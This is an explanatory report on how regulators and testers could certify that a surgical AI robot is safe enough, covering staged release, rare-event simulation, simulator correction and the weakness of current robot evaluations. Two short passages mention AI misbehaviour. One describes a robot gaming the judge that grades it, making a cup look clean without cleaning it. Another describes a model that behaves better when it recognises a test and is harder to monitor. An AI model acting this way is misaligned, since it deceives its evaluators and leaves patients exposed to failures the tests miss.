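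Assessors can also use formal interviews to turn experts' judgements into probabilities. This makes the experts' reasoning easier to inspect, but it doesn't make it correct. Experts have approved some very poor systems. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) points out that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

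In a later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), the same researchers urge companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. Until somebody does this for surgical AI, a prior confidence of 90% will be hard to defend, and one of 50% doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. Assessors must also avoid counting evidence twice. If trials on pig organs helped persuade them of the 90%, they can't count those trials among the 830.

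### Releasing the robot in stages

Even well-founded 90% confidence in a claim leaves a 10% chance that it is wrong, and most of the risk to the first patients comes from that 10%. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example from aviation. If 90% of newly certified airliner models had an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, but the other 10% had one on 1 flight in 100, somebody boarding a new model would face an accident risk of about 1 in 1,000.

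If there is a 90% chance that the gallbladder robot injures 1 patient in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it injures 1 in 50, the first patient's risk is about 1 in 480, twice the limit. Lowering the 1 in 10,000 rate would hardly change this. A backup claim would help much more. If separate evidence showed that the rate could not exceed 1 in 200 even if the main claim were wrong, the first patient's risk would fall to about 1 in 1,700.

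Safe use soon rules out the worst possibilities. A robot that injures 1 patient in 50 has only a 13% chance of completing 100 operations without an injury. According to a formula quoted by Zhao and colleagues, about 45 injury-free operations would bring the next patient's average risk down to 1 in 1,000, even if assessors could not set a maximum for the robot's injury rate. Having 95% confidence that the robot meets the limit is a stronger claim and takes 830 injury-free operations. Each claim has a different least favourable prior, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using the wrong one gives results that are too optimistic.

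Staged release uses this early learning. The robot first treats a few patients, and each stage without an injury supports a larger one. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) had already argued that an aircraft regulator needs only enough confidence for a small fleet's first six months, and can then use that experience to judge the next six months of a larger fleet.

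The table gives some of the results that Bishop and colleagues calculated for a 95% chance of no accident during the next stage.

| Prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault | Size of next stage, as a multiple of all accident-free use so far |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |

An assessor with 90% prior confidence could justify another 150 operations after 50 without an accident, and another 600 if all 200 were accident-free. By the 1993 formula, an assessor with no prior knowledge could justify only about three more after the first 50.

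These figures assume that the system may have no dangerous faults, which nobody could plausibly claim for the gallbladder robot. Even at 1 injury in 10,000 operations, the robot would have a 5% chance of injuring somebody within 500. Bishop and colleagues accept the calculation as an approximation for a short early period when the failure rate is very low but not zero. The calculation could therefore help to plan roughly the first hundred operations, but not a national release.

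A growing fleet reaches the number of operations its evidence supports sooner. If the evidence supports five times as many operations as the fleet has completed without an accident, one accident-free year covers five more years at a constant fleet size, but only about 17 more months if new machines enter service at a steady rate throughout. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, so the evidence covers only the first ten months of expansion. Adding three a month for the first year instead extends this to more than 15 months.

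Surgery adds a delay, because an operation strictly counts as free of serious injury only if surgeons haven't rebuilt the duct within a year. A certifier could avoid waiting a year between stages by watching for earlier signs, such as bile leaks, but would miss some injuries.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) defends releasing a system whose expected safety is acceptable but uncertain, if feedback after release reduces the uncertainty quickly. The main objection to doing this with patients is that the earliest ones take the largest risk, while later ones get most of the benefit of what doctors learn. Doctors should at least tell patients which stage of the release they are in.

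### Updates and new conditions

When the manufacturer updates the software, the trial evidence comes from a version the hospital no longer uses. Zhao and colleagues give a formula that lets assessors keep some of that evidence if they can state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. The table applies the formula to a gallbladder robot whose old version had 90% prior confidence and completed 830 procedures without a failure.

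| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Failure-free procedures needed with the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 240 |
| 90% | about 1,450 |
| 80% | about 2,190 |

A doubt of just 1% requires 240 more procedures. With 10% doubt, the new version needs more trials than the old one did. Assessors might then prefer to start again, but they would need the 90% prior confidence in the new version itself, and here they know only how it compares with the old one.

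A longer record for the old version can even increase the number of failure-free procedures the new one needs. If assessors are 80% sure that the new version is no worse, and the old one completed 10,000 procedures without a failure instead of 830, the new one needs about 2,990. In the least favourable case, the old version has such a good record because it was exceptionally safe, while the new one is just over the limit.

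Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations the engineers didn't mean to affect, so 99% confidence will often be hard to justify. A history of steady improvement isn't enough to justify it either, because the latest change could have sharply increased the failure rate, as Zhao and colleagues note in their 2019 paper.

The same reasoning applies when the conditions change but the software doesn't. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving. Difficult situations fall from 14% to 9% of the total, so the assessors are 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. They are also 80% sure that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000, and they want to show that the summer rate is below 1 in 1,000. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter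 scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

That is the favourable direction. If a hospital instead moved the gallbladder robot from planned operations to emergencies, conditions would be harder, so assessors could not claim they were no worse than before. The robot would need new trials on emergency patients.

### Records with missing details

All these calculations depend on what hospitals record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that list failures without giving their type. Its example is a safety monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger.

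Not knowing the type of failure makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it can make an enormous difference after one failure. An assessor who doesn't know the type may calculate that a limited number of further successes will restore 95% confidence, while one who knows it may find that no number will. This could happen if the second assessor believes that a good monitor sometimes raises false alarms but never misses a danger, because a single missed danger would then show that the monitor isn't good. If other evidence shows that even good monitors sometimes make both kinds of error, confidence can recover, but in one extreme case it takes about a thousand times as many successes as the calculation without types suggests. A method designed to be cautious can therefore give an optimistic answer when the records are incomplete. Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the result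 for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest.

For the gallbladder robot, the log should therefore show whether each failure came from misidentified anatomy, a wrong movement or a badly placed clip. The study covers missing details but not incorrect ones, which may be a bigger problem in surgery. When a surgeon stops the robot just before a cut, a reviewer has to judge from the video whether it would have cut the wrong duct. In a test that counts wrong cuts as failures, including those the surgeon prevents, one mistaken judgement could let the robot pass after 830 procedures when it should have needed at least 5,400.

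## Simulation and extrapolation for rare failures

Simulated operations cost much less than real ones and put nobody at risk, but measuring a low failure rate with plain random simulation can take millions of runs. In this method, a program draws simulated patients at random, runs the robot on each one and counts the failures. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) gives the typical error in the estimated rate, as a fraction of the true rate *p*, as about 1 ÷ √(*Np*) after *N* runs. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% therefore takes 1 million runs, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 10 million, because both estimates require about 100 failures. At a minute per run, 10 million runs would occupy one computer for 19 years, or 1,000 computers for a week.

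Engineers have two main ways to reduce this number. Both use most of the runs to test dangerous cases, and both can miss a type of failure altogether.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality. To correct for this, they weight each simulated case by its real frequency divided by its frequency in the simulator.

Suppose inflamed tissue hides the duct in 1 patient in 1,000. The robot cuts the wrong duct in 1 in 100 of these patients and never in anyone else, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Engineers simulate 20,000 operations, half on patients with hidden ducts and half on the ordinary mix of patients, and see about 100 failures. Hidden ducts are about 500 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so they give each failure a weight of 0.002. The weighted total is 0.2 failures in 20,000 operations,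 or 1 in 100,000. This estimate is about as precise as one from 10 million simulated operations on the ordinary mix.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the robot also cuts the wrong duct in 1 in 20,000 of the other patients, because of a reflection off a clip. Its true failure rate would then be about 6 in 100,000. The simulation includes only about 10,000 of these patients, so it has a 61% chance of showing no such failures. The engineers would then report a precise-looking 1 in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate. If one such failure did appear, its weight of 2 would raise the estimate to 11 in 100,000. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that importance sampling must account for every important group of failures, or it may systematically underestimate the rate without anyone noticing.

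In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) always draw some cases from the ordinary distribution, as in the example above, to prevent any single weight from becoming enormous. They also derive an upper confidence bound that allows for failures the runs did not show. For the original 20,000 runs, with about 100 hidden-duct failures, their formula gives a bound of about 1 in 1,100 at 95% confidence, nearly 90 times the estimate. Most of the difference is an allowance for unseen failures with a weight of 2. Reducing that allowance to 1 in 100,000 would take about 1.7 million runs, far more than the estimate needed.

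*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) describes a method that avoids hidden underestimation of failure probability, but only if, roughly, making a dangerous input more extreme never makes the system safe again. This assumption may be reasonable for wind speed, but anatomy has no single scale that runs from safe to dangerous.

### Subset simulation

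Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events. Zuev explains the idea with coin tosses. Seventeen heads in a row come up only about once in 131,000 attempts, but each head has a probability of one half, which is easy to measure. Multiplying the 17 probabilities gives the probability of the whole run.

For the robot, engineers need a measure of how close each operation came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the blade and the main duct. Suppose they simulate 1,000 operations, and in the closest 100 the blade comes within 8 mm of the duct. Starting from these 100, a program makes small random changes to the anatomy, favouring anatomy that is common in real patients, and keeps a change only if the blade still comes within 8 mm. After 900 more runs, the engineers have 1,000 operations within 8 mm. In the closest tenth of those, the blade might come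 within 5 mm. Further rounds might reach 3 mm, then 1 mm, then contact. Each of the five stages has a probability of 1 in 10, so the estimate is that the blade touches the duct in 1 operation in 100,000. The calculation takes 4,600 runs, but the estimate is less precise than one from 10 million plain runs.

This method can miss a failure that gives no warning. A robot that mistakes the main duct for the cystic duct may keep its blade well away from the main duct in one patient and move straight to it in the next, whose ducts look slightly more alike. Engineers who keep only the operations with the smallest distances would concentrate on patients with crowded anatomy and might never simulate those whose ducts look alike.

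*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives mathematical examples of this problem. In one, a system can fail in two ways, and the first is about 110 times as likely as the second. The margin before the first failure shrinks slowly at first and then quickly, while the margin before the second does the opposite, so the simulation moves towards the less likely failure. In *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022), 100 repetitions on a function of this kind produced two separate clusters of estimates. Repeating a simulation can reveal the problem, but only if some of the repetitions find the likelier failure.

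### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Engineers also use simulators to search for failures, which they call falsification. A search program tries the anatomy, lighting and instrument positions most likely to make the robot fail, and the engineers can then fix the problems it finds. The number of failures found does not measure how often the robot would fail in real procedures, because a search might find 40 ways to cut the wrong duct that would each happen once a century and miss one that would happen every week.

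*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) gives an example from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. For one network, an ordinary verification program returns a single input that breaks a safety rule. A counting method proves that at least 2.35% of the inputs covered by the rule break it. This percentage is not a failure rate in flight, because the count treats all inputs as equally likely, but aircraft meet some situations much more often than others.

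Finding failures and estimating their frequency work well together. Dietrich and colleagues first search for the region where failures are concentrated, then use importance sampling to estimate how often they happen. A certifier should ask for the failure region, the estimated failure rate, and how often the conditions behind each type of failure occur in practice.

### Extrapolating from measured margins

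Testers can also estimate a failure rate without observing any failures. They measure the smallest distance between blade and duct in each operation, then use the closest approaches to estimate how often the distance would reach zero. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record, provides curves for this purpose. Testers choose a threshold, fit a curve to the distances below it, and extend the curve to zero. The shape parameter controls how quickly the curve falls.

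Suppose testers measure 2,000 operations, and the blade comes within 5 mm of the duct in 100 of them. In those 100, it goes an average of 0.6 mm past that threshold. The table shows three curves with this average.

| Shape parameter | Estimated rate at which the blade reaches the duct |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 29 million |
| 0 | 1 in 83,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 14,000 |

With 100 measurements, the typical error in the shape parameter is about 0.1, so testers could not reliably tell these curves apart, even though the highest estimate is about 2,000 times the lowest. Extrapolating a short way beyond the data is much less error-prone, so the method would be more useful for estimating how often the blade comes within 2 mm.

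The curve also assumes that the close approaches and the injuries have the same causes. Breitung gives the example of metal under load, which stretches in proportion to the force until it reaches its elastic limit and then behaves differently. He also cites the Challenger space shuttle disaster as a warning about extrapolation. In the gallbladder operation, the distance from blade to duct gives information about inaccurate movements but very little about misidentification, in which the robot moves accurately to the wrong place.

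### Whether the simulated rate is the real one

All these calculations can at best give the failure rate in the simulator. He and colleagues point out that a simulator contains estimates of the machine and its surroundings, and that errors in either can make the risk look too low. If hidden ducts occur in 3 patients per 1,000 instead of the 1 assumed in the simulator, the robot in the importance sampling example injures 3 patients in 100,000, and more runs would make the simulator's estimate more precise without correcting it.

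A simulator for the gallbladder robot would have to reproduce how inflamed tissue stretches and tears, how blood and smoke from heated instruments hide the duct, and how often unusual anatomy occurs. Rare injuries probably depend on these conditions, so a simulator could predict ordinary operations well and still get the injury rate wrong. The SurgVIL trials give a rough idea of how far off the rate could be, although they used a physical model instead of a computer simulation. The robot failed more than three times as often on abnormal tissue as on the artificial model.

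Some newer simulators learn from recordings and generate video of what would happen after each movement. They are quicker to set up than simulators based on physics. However, they can show events that would not happen, and the movement they show is still often inaccurate. They also depend on what the recordings contain. Hansen and colleagues excluded organs in which the artery crossed the duct, so a simulator trained only on their data would have no examples of how such an organ looks or moves.

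### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Testers can measure a simulator's error by running the same trials in simulation and in reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses these paired trials to correct the average score from a larger set of simulations. Suppose a robot averages 70% in 60 real trials and 80% in the matching simulations, so the simulator overestimates its score by 10 percentage points. If the robot then averages 78% in 700 further simulations, the corrected estimate is 68%.

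The researchers tested the method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They made 3D models of about 120 real objects and matched the simulator's cameras, table and background to the laboratory's. The savings depended on the correlation between real and simulated scores, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means one does not help predict the other.

| Robot program | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
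|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General program, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General program, three easier starting positions | about −0.05 | none |

The last two rows are for the same program. It succeeded more often without the hardest starting position, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. In the other two cases, running more simulations reduced the uncertainty at first, but the rest came from the 60 real trials, and even 50,000 simulations could not remove it.

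This is a bad sign for rare failures, because a robot good enough for surgery succeeds almost every time, which leaves very little variation for a simulator to predict. The estimates are also far less precise than surgery requires. For the program trained on one task, simulation narrowed the confidence interval from about 19 percentage points to 16, while a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 is 0.1 percentage points.

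To correct a simulator at that level, testers would have to measure how often the robot injures a real patient after succeeding on the simulated version of the same patient. Showing that this happens in fewer than 1 operation in 1,000 takes 2,995 paired trials without a single such injury, as many as testing the robot directly. Comparing a measurement that varies in every operation, such as the distance from blade to duct, between the real and simulated versions could show much sooner that a simulator is wrong.

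### The RoMA certificate

Levy and Perl propose a way to certify AI systems from their inputs and outputs alone. A public authority first sets a limit on the failure rate and states the conditions it covers, such as how much glare or camera noise the system must withstand. The developer then uses a statistical tool called RoMA to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is within the limit.

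*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) starts with an image that a neural network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores and calculates how often they would exceed a danger threshold. In one example, the scores from 10,000 copies averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold was 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gave a failure probability of about 4%.

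At a failure rate of 4%, hundreds of the 10,000 copies should cross the threshold, so the data can confirm the fitted curve. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a threshold about 4.3 standard deviations above the average. A sample of 1,000 copies, the number used in most of the experiments, has only about a 1% chance of including a score that high. If the real scores were spread 10% more widely than the fitted curve, the true failure rate would be five times the estimate. RoMA tests whether the scores fit a normal distribution, but no test can check the curve where there are no data.

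Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images produced normally distributed scores. A mathematical transformation made the scores for most of the others fit a normal distribution, but the tool still returned no answer for about 10% of images in one experiment and 18% in another.

The comparison in which RoMA came within 1 percentage point of the exact answer covered only six small artificial networks, although Levy and Perl suggest that it included the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. In the original study, *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), the exact method ran for 24 hours without finishing on each of the five aircraft networks tried, so there were no exact answers to compare with RoMA's estimates. As a partial check, RoMA estimated that 2.79% of inputs broke the rule for the network with the proven minimum of 2.35%. This is consistent with the minimum but does not show how accurate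 the estimate is.

The six artificial networks had failure rates between 10.6% and 95%. An error of 1 percentage point hardly matters at those rates, but it equals 1,000 failures in 100,000. A tool with errors of that size could not distinguish a system that fails 1 time in 100,000 from one that fails 1 time in 100. RoMA also slightly underestimated the failure rate for four of the six networks. To validate the tool for rare failures, researchers would need networks with known failure rates near 1 in 100,000.

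Levy and Perl cover a whole category of images by averaging the results for many images and adding a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality makes no assumption about how the results vary, so it needs very large samples. A margin of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence requires about 15 billion images, compared with about 300,000 failure-free trials in a direct test. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon safe systems. Their example, an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, is a proof of concept, with no results from a real system. They set the limit per hour but measure failures per altered image, and they don't explain how to convert one into the other.

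For the gallbladder robot, RoMA could help measure how well the duct-finding network copes with blur or smoke. But slightly altering an image of normal anatomy won't produce an artery that crosses the duct, so the tool would have to start from images of patients who have one. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which could lead to an unsafe system being certified. The first stage of their proposal does not depend on RoMA, so an authority could combine that stage with any of the other tests.

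### How regulators approve automatic landing

Aviation regulators have long accepted simulation as evidence of very low failure rates in automatic landing. Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (1968), combined computer analysis with flight demonstrations. The current European rule, *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (European Union Aviation Safety Agency, 2022), gives acceptable probabilities for several kinds of bad landing, first with all conditions varying normally, and then with one condition, such as the aircraft's weight, at its worst value.

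| Event | Normal variation | One condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touching down less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centre line of a 45 m wide runway | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touching the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

Demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 1 million through landings alone would take about 3 million landings without a failure. Developers typically fly about 100. If all 100 succeed, they show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Engineers use these landings to check the simulator, comparing measurements from each one, such as the touchdown point and the rate of descent, with the simulator's predictions. This comparison can reveal errors in the simulator even when every landing is safe.

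Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016), in *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System*, applied subset simulation to a system for small aircraft. They simulated 500 landings at each of six levels, or about 3,000. Plain simulation would need about 8 million landings to estimate a rate of 1 in 1 million with the same typical error of 35%. They found that the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway at touchdown would exceed 2.5 degrees in 1 landing in 1 million, well within the limit of 5 degrees. The study covered wind, gusts, the effect of the ground on lift, and altimeter errors. They said they still had to examine stronger winds, other sensor errors and uncertainty about the aircraft's aerodynamics.

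EASA restricts how far developers can extrapolate from simulation. They should test the system in the strongest steady wind that the simulation covers. If they can't, EASA may accept at least four landings in 80% of that wind, if the system still has a satisfactory margin and the simulator matches the flights. A developer that wants approval for airports up to 8,000 feet has to make test landings at 5,000 feet or above. Approval up to 10,000 feet requires test landings at 9,000 feet or above, and EASA gives no credit for simulation at 11,000 feet or higher.

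A runway is much easier to model than a patient. It has a known width and slope, and it does not move when the aircraft touches it. EASA supplies developers with models of the wind and of the radio signals that guide the aircraft. There is no agreed equivalent for gallbladder patients, covering how often each kind of anatomy occurs, how stiff inflamed tissue is and how much it bleeds. A landing system can also abandon a bad approach and try again, even close to the ground, whereas a surgical robot can't undo a cut.

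The same approach could still work for wrong instrument movements, which have a tenth of the gallbladder robot's error budget. Testers could compare the simulated and real distances between blade and duct in a hundred or more operations, including difficult ones, and then use the simulator to estimate how often the blade would reach the duct. Misidentification, which has most of the budget, is much harder to estimate this way because it may give no measurable warning. If the FDA or another regulator accepted simulation, it could adapt EASA's altitude rule and not count simulated operations on anatomy that differs too much from anything in the real trials. A manufacturer that wanted its robot to operate on patients whose artery crosses the duct would then have to test it on organs with that anatomy.

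## What current AI evaluations can show

Researchers usually test a learned robot program, or policy, 10 to 50 times on each task. Even if a robot succeeded 50 times out of 50, its failure rate could be as high as 1 in 17, nearly 60 times the gallbladder robot's limit. A few recent evaluations include thousands of trials but divide them among several programs and tasks. Larger tests would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not correct wrong reference answers or unrealistic test conditions.

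### How researchers test robots

Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands that learn to handle objects. Of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments, 19 never give the number of trials, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Among the 39 papers that give a number for each task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. Papers published since 2025 are slightly more likely to report the number of trials, but that number has not grown. The figure of 19 may be too high, because Abuelsamen used a language model to help read the papers and at first found 34 without a trial count, but a second check found counts in 15 of them.

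Of the 113 papers, 98 define success, but no two definitions are the same. In one paper on grasping, the robot has to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds. In another, holding it for half a second in simulation is enough. A third paper scores its trials under two sets of thresholds, and the choice of set can change the success rate by nearly 20 percentage points. In a fourth, the robot's program determines when the attempt is finished, and the researchers measure the result then.

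A 90% success rate with retries is not equivalent to 90% at the first attempt, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control. For the gallbladder robot's two cuts, only the first attempt matters because a cut can't be undone.

A trial can count as a success even after a serious mistake. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of 120 simulated household tasks, shows a robot that dropped a milk jug outside the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake, but still completed its task. RoboLab's software logs wrong grasps, drops and collisions separately from success. A surgical test would need a similar log, because a robot that cut the wrong tube and then the right one could pass a test that checked only whether the right tube was cut.

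### What a perfect score means

Yang and colleagues ran each RoboLab task 10 times. They estimate a 95% confidence interval for a single task of about 30 percentage points either side of a success rate near 50%, and 19 points either side of one near 90%. The second interval would run from 71% to 109%, because the approximation behind it breaks down near 100%, the success rate a surgical robot has to approach. An exact calculation shows that 10 successes out of 10 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Yang and colleagues advise readers to treat single-task results as rough indications and rely on the totals.

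Two correct calculations can also give different upper bounds on the failure rate for the same test. For 20 successes out of 20, Gao and colleagues give a one-sided upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate, and a two-sided interval in which the success rate could be as low as 83.2%, a failure rate of 16.8%. Both use 95% confidence, but the one-sided calculation allows a 5% chance that the true failure rate is above the bound, while the two-sided one allows 2.5% at each end. The bounds for the gallbladder robot are one-sided because a certifier only needs to know that the failure rate is not too high. A manufacturer should state which kind it is using.

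The bootstrap, a popular way of calculating confidence intervals, draws new samples at random from the observed results and measures how much their average varies. If every result is a success, every new sample contains only successes, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) gives more detail than most papers. It tests each task 32 times, repeats the experiment with three random seeds, and reports 95% bootstrap intervals. For 32 successes in 32 trials, a bootstrap interval would show no uncertainty, but the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 8.9%.

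Most of these tests are meant to compare programs, and they often have too few trials even for that. According to Gao and colleagues, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each program. Abuelsamen quotes a warning from another research team that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

Even a correct ranking of programs does not show how often each one fails. In RoboArena, a real-robot comparison across seven institutions, people watch two programs without knowing which is which and choose the better one. RoboLab ranked four programs in the same order as RoboArena, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24. Yet the top-ranked program succeeded in 28% of RoboLab's trials.

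### The largest real-robot tests

*X2Real* (2026) explains that real trials are slow because people have to set up the scene, watch for danger, judge the result and put everything back. Some laboratories have automated most of this work. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, in which one robot station ran about 850 trials a day of opening and closing a drawer, with three human interventions in 24 hours.

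*ScaleEvals* (2026) describes more than 3,000 real trials of five programs. An AI model generates a task from the objects in front of the robot, the robot attempts it, and the system grades the result automatically. The next task starts from wherever the objects end up. Each station completes 23 trials an hour, with 98% less human labour than before.

The table compares this evaluation with three others. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports over 700 real trials on each of three tasks. Gao and colleagues describe a study that used Veo, a video-generating model, to predict robots' performance and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a program and five tasks. Abuelsamen describes a study that ran nearly 2,000 real trials on nine robot stations, with 50 trials of each program per task and condition.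 The bounds are calculated as if no trial failed, although many did, and as if trials were divided equally where group sizes are not given.

| Evaluation | Real trials | Bound if all trials tested one program on one task | Trials in each group | Bound for one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo study | 1,600 | 1 in 530 | 40 per version and task | 1 in 14 |
| Nine-station study | 2,000 | 1 in 670 | 50 per program, task and condition | 1 in 17 |
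| *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation* | 2,100 | 1 in 700 | 700 per task | 1 in 230 |
| *ScaleEvals* | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 600 per program | 1 in 200 |

The largest of these tests would therefore be just big enough to demonstrate the gallbladder robot's limit, if all its trials had been run on one program without a failure. At 23 trials an hour, one station could finish 2,995 trials in about five and a half days.

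Surgical trials can't each start where the last one ended, because that requires actions the robot can reverse. A robot can open the same drawer hundreds of times but can cut a cystic duct only once, so every surgical trial needs a new organ that somebody has to prepare. Trials that follow on from each other may also be correlated, so 3,000 of them could be weaker evidence than trials on 3,000 separate organs.

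### Wrong reference answers

To measure how often the robot's network misidentifies the duct, testers need to know which tube is the duct. Suppose they use recorded operations in which surgeons have marked it, and the surgeons are wrong in 5 recordings per 1,000. A perfect network would appear to fail 5 times per 1,000, which is most of the 7 that the fault tree allows. Testing it on a million recordings would not lower that rate.

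A panel of experts could review every recording in which the network and the surgeon disagree. If the network were perfect, the panel would have to check only about 15 of 3,000 recordings. But the panel would miss recordings in which both made the same mistake, which is plausible because the network may have learned mistakes from surgeons' labels. Testers could find these shared mistakes only with evidence that doesn't depend on a surgeon's eye, such as dye imaging or dissection of the organ afterwards.

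Automatic judges can make too many errors to verify a failure limit of 1 in 1,000. AutoEval puts a judge into use once its accuracy exceeds 95%. A judge that was wrong 5% of the time would misjudge about 150 of 3,000 trials, while a robot at the limit would fail about 3. Accuracy can also drop sharply on new material. Gao and colleagues cite a judge that scored 99% on the first-person videos it had trained on and 62% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%.

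Missed failures are the more dangerous kind of error. If a judge misses half of all failures at random, testers need about 5,990 trials without a recorded failure instead of 2,995. If it misses every failure of one type, such as a clip that also pinches the main duct behind it, no number of trials will reveal those failures. Gao and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each type of failure. They also warn developers not to train a robot with the same judge that will grade it, because the robot may learn to produce results that only look right, such as making a cup appear clean without cleaning it.

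### Tests unlike real use

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks on which many robot programs succeed more than 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues describe two studies that changed the test conditions. In one, changing the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings reduced success rates from above 90% to 0%. Some programs kept making the same movements after the scene had changed, which suggests that they had memorised them. In the other, moving the camera reduced one program's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. A third study found that a small program with no component for reading instructions scored almost as well on LIBERO as the best programs, so high scores on the original tasks were poor evidence that a program understood its instructions.

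It is hard to predict which changes in conditions will affect performance. Yang and colleagues varied the conditions for π0.5, the best program they tested, on two simple tasks. It succeeded in 90–100% of trials under different lighting, about 85% with different backgrounds, and 60% when they moved the camera on the robot's wrist. The samples are small, but they suggest that changing the look of a scene, as the red dye did in the SRT-H experiment, may be an easy test to pass.

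### What averages leave out

π0.5's overall success rate on RoboLab was 28%. It succeeded in 65.7% of the tasks that involve counting, but in only 10% of those that depend on understanding what an object can be used for. When the instructions were vague, its overall rate fell to 15.3%. No single figure describes how this program would perform for a particular user.

An average also depends on the weight given to each part. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, as a robot controller on 42 tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark. RoboDojo gives equal weight to five groups of tasks, although the groups contain different numbers of tasks, so its result differs from the average over all 2,100 trials. Neither average necessarily reflects how often a user would need each task. For the gallbladder robot, the weights should be the shares of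 patients with each kind of anatomy and inflammation.

Testers can look for weak groups more efficiently than by choosing cases at random. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation* uses a statistical model to choose the combination of camera position, object position, wording and other conditions that would be most informative to test next. Testers then have to reweight the results, as in importance sampling, before estimating an overall failure rate.

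### Models that recognise a test

An AI model that recognised a test might behave better during it than in real use, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal the difference. A network trained only to imitate surgical movements is unlikely to do this, but a robot that used a general-purpose language model to plan its steps might. Its users would have to rely on monitoring it during procedures, but the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that AI systems in general are getting harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

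### Measuring consistency

Most benchmarks for language models count how often a model gets a question right in a single attempt, or at least once in several. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how often models are right every time. It has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants. Most people find the questions easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

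The best five of the 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly in a single attempt, and in every family they produced a right answer at least once in four attempts. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

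Being right at least once in four attempts is useful if someone can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. A robot about to cut a duct has one attempt, so it doesn't help the patient if the robot would have identified the duct correctly on another try. The types of error also matter for surgery, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

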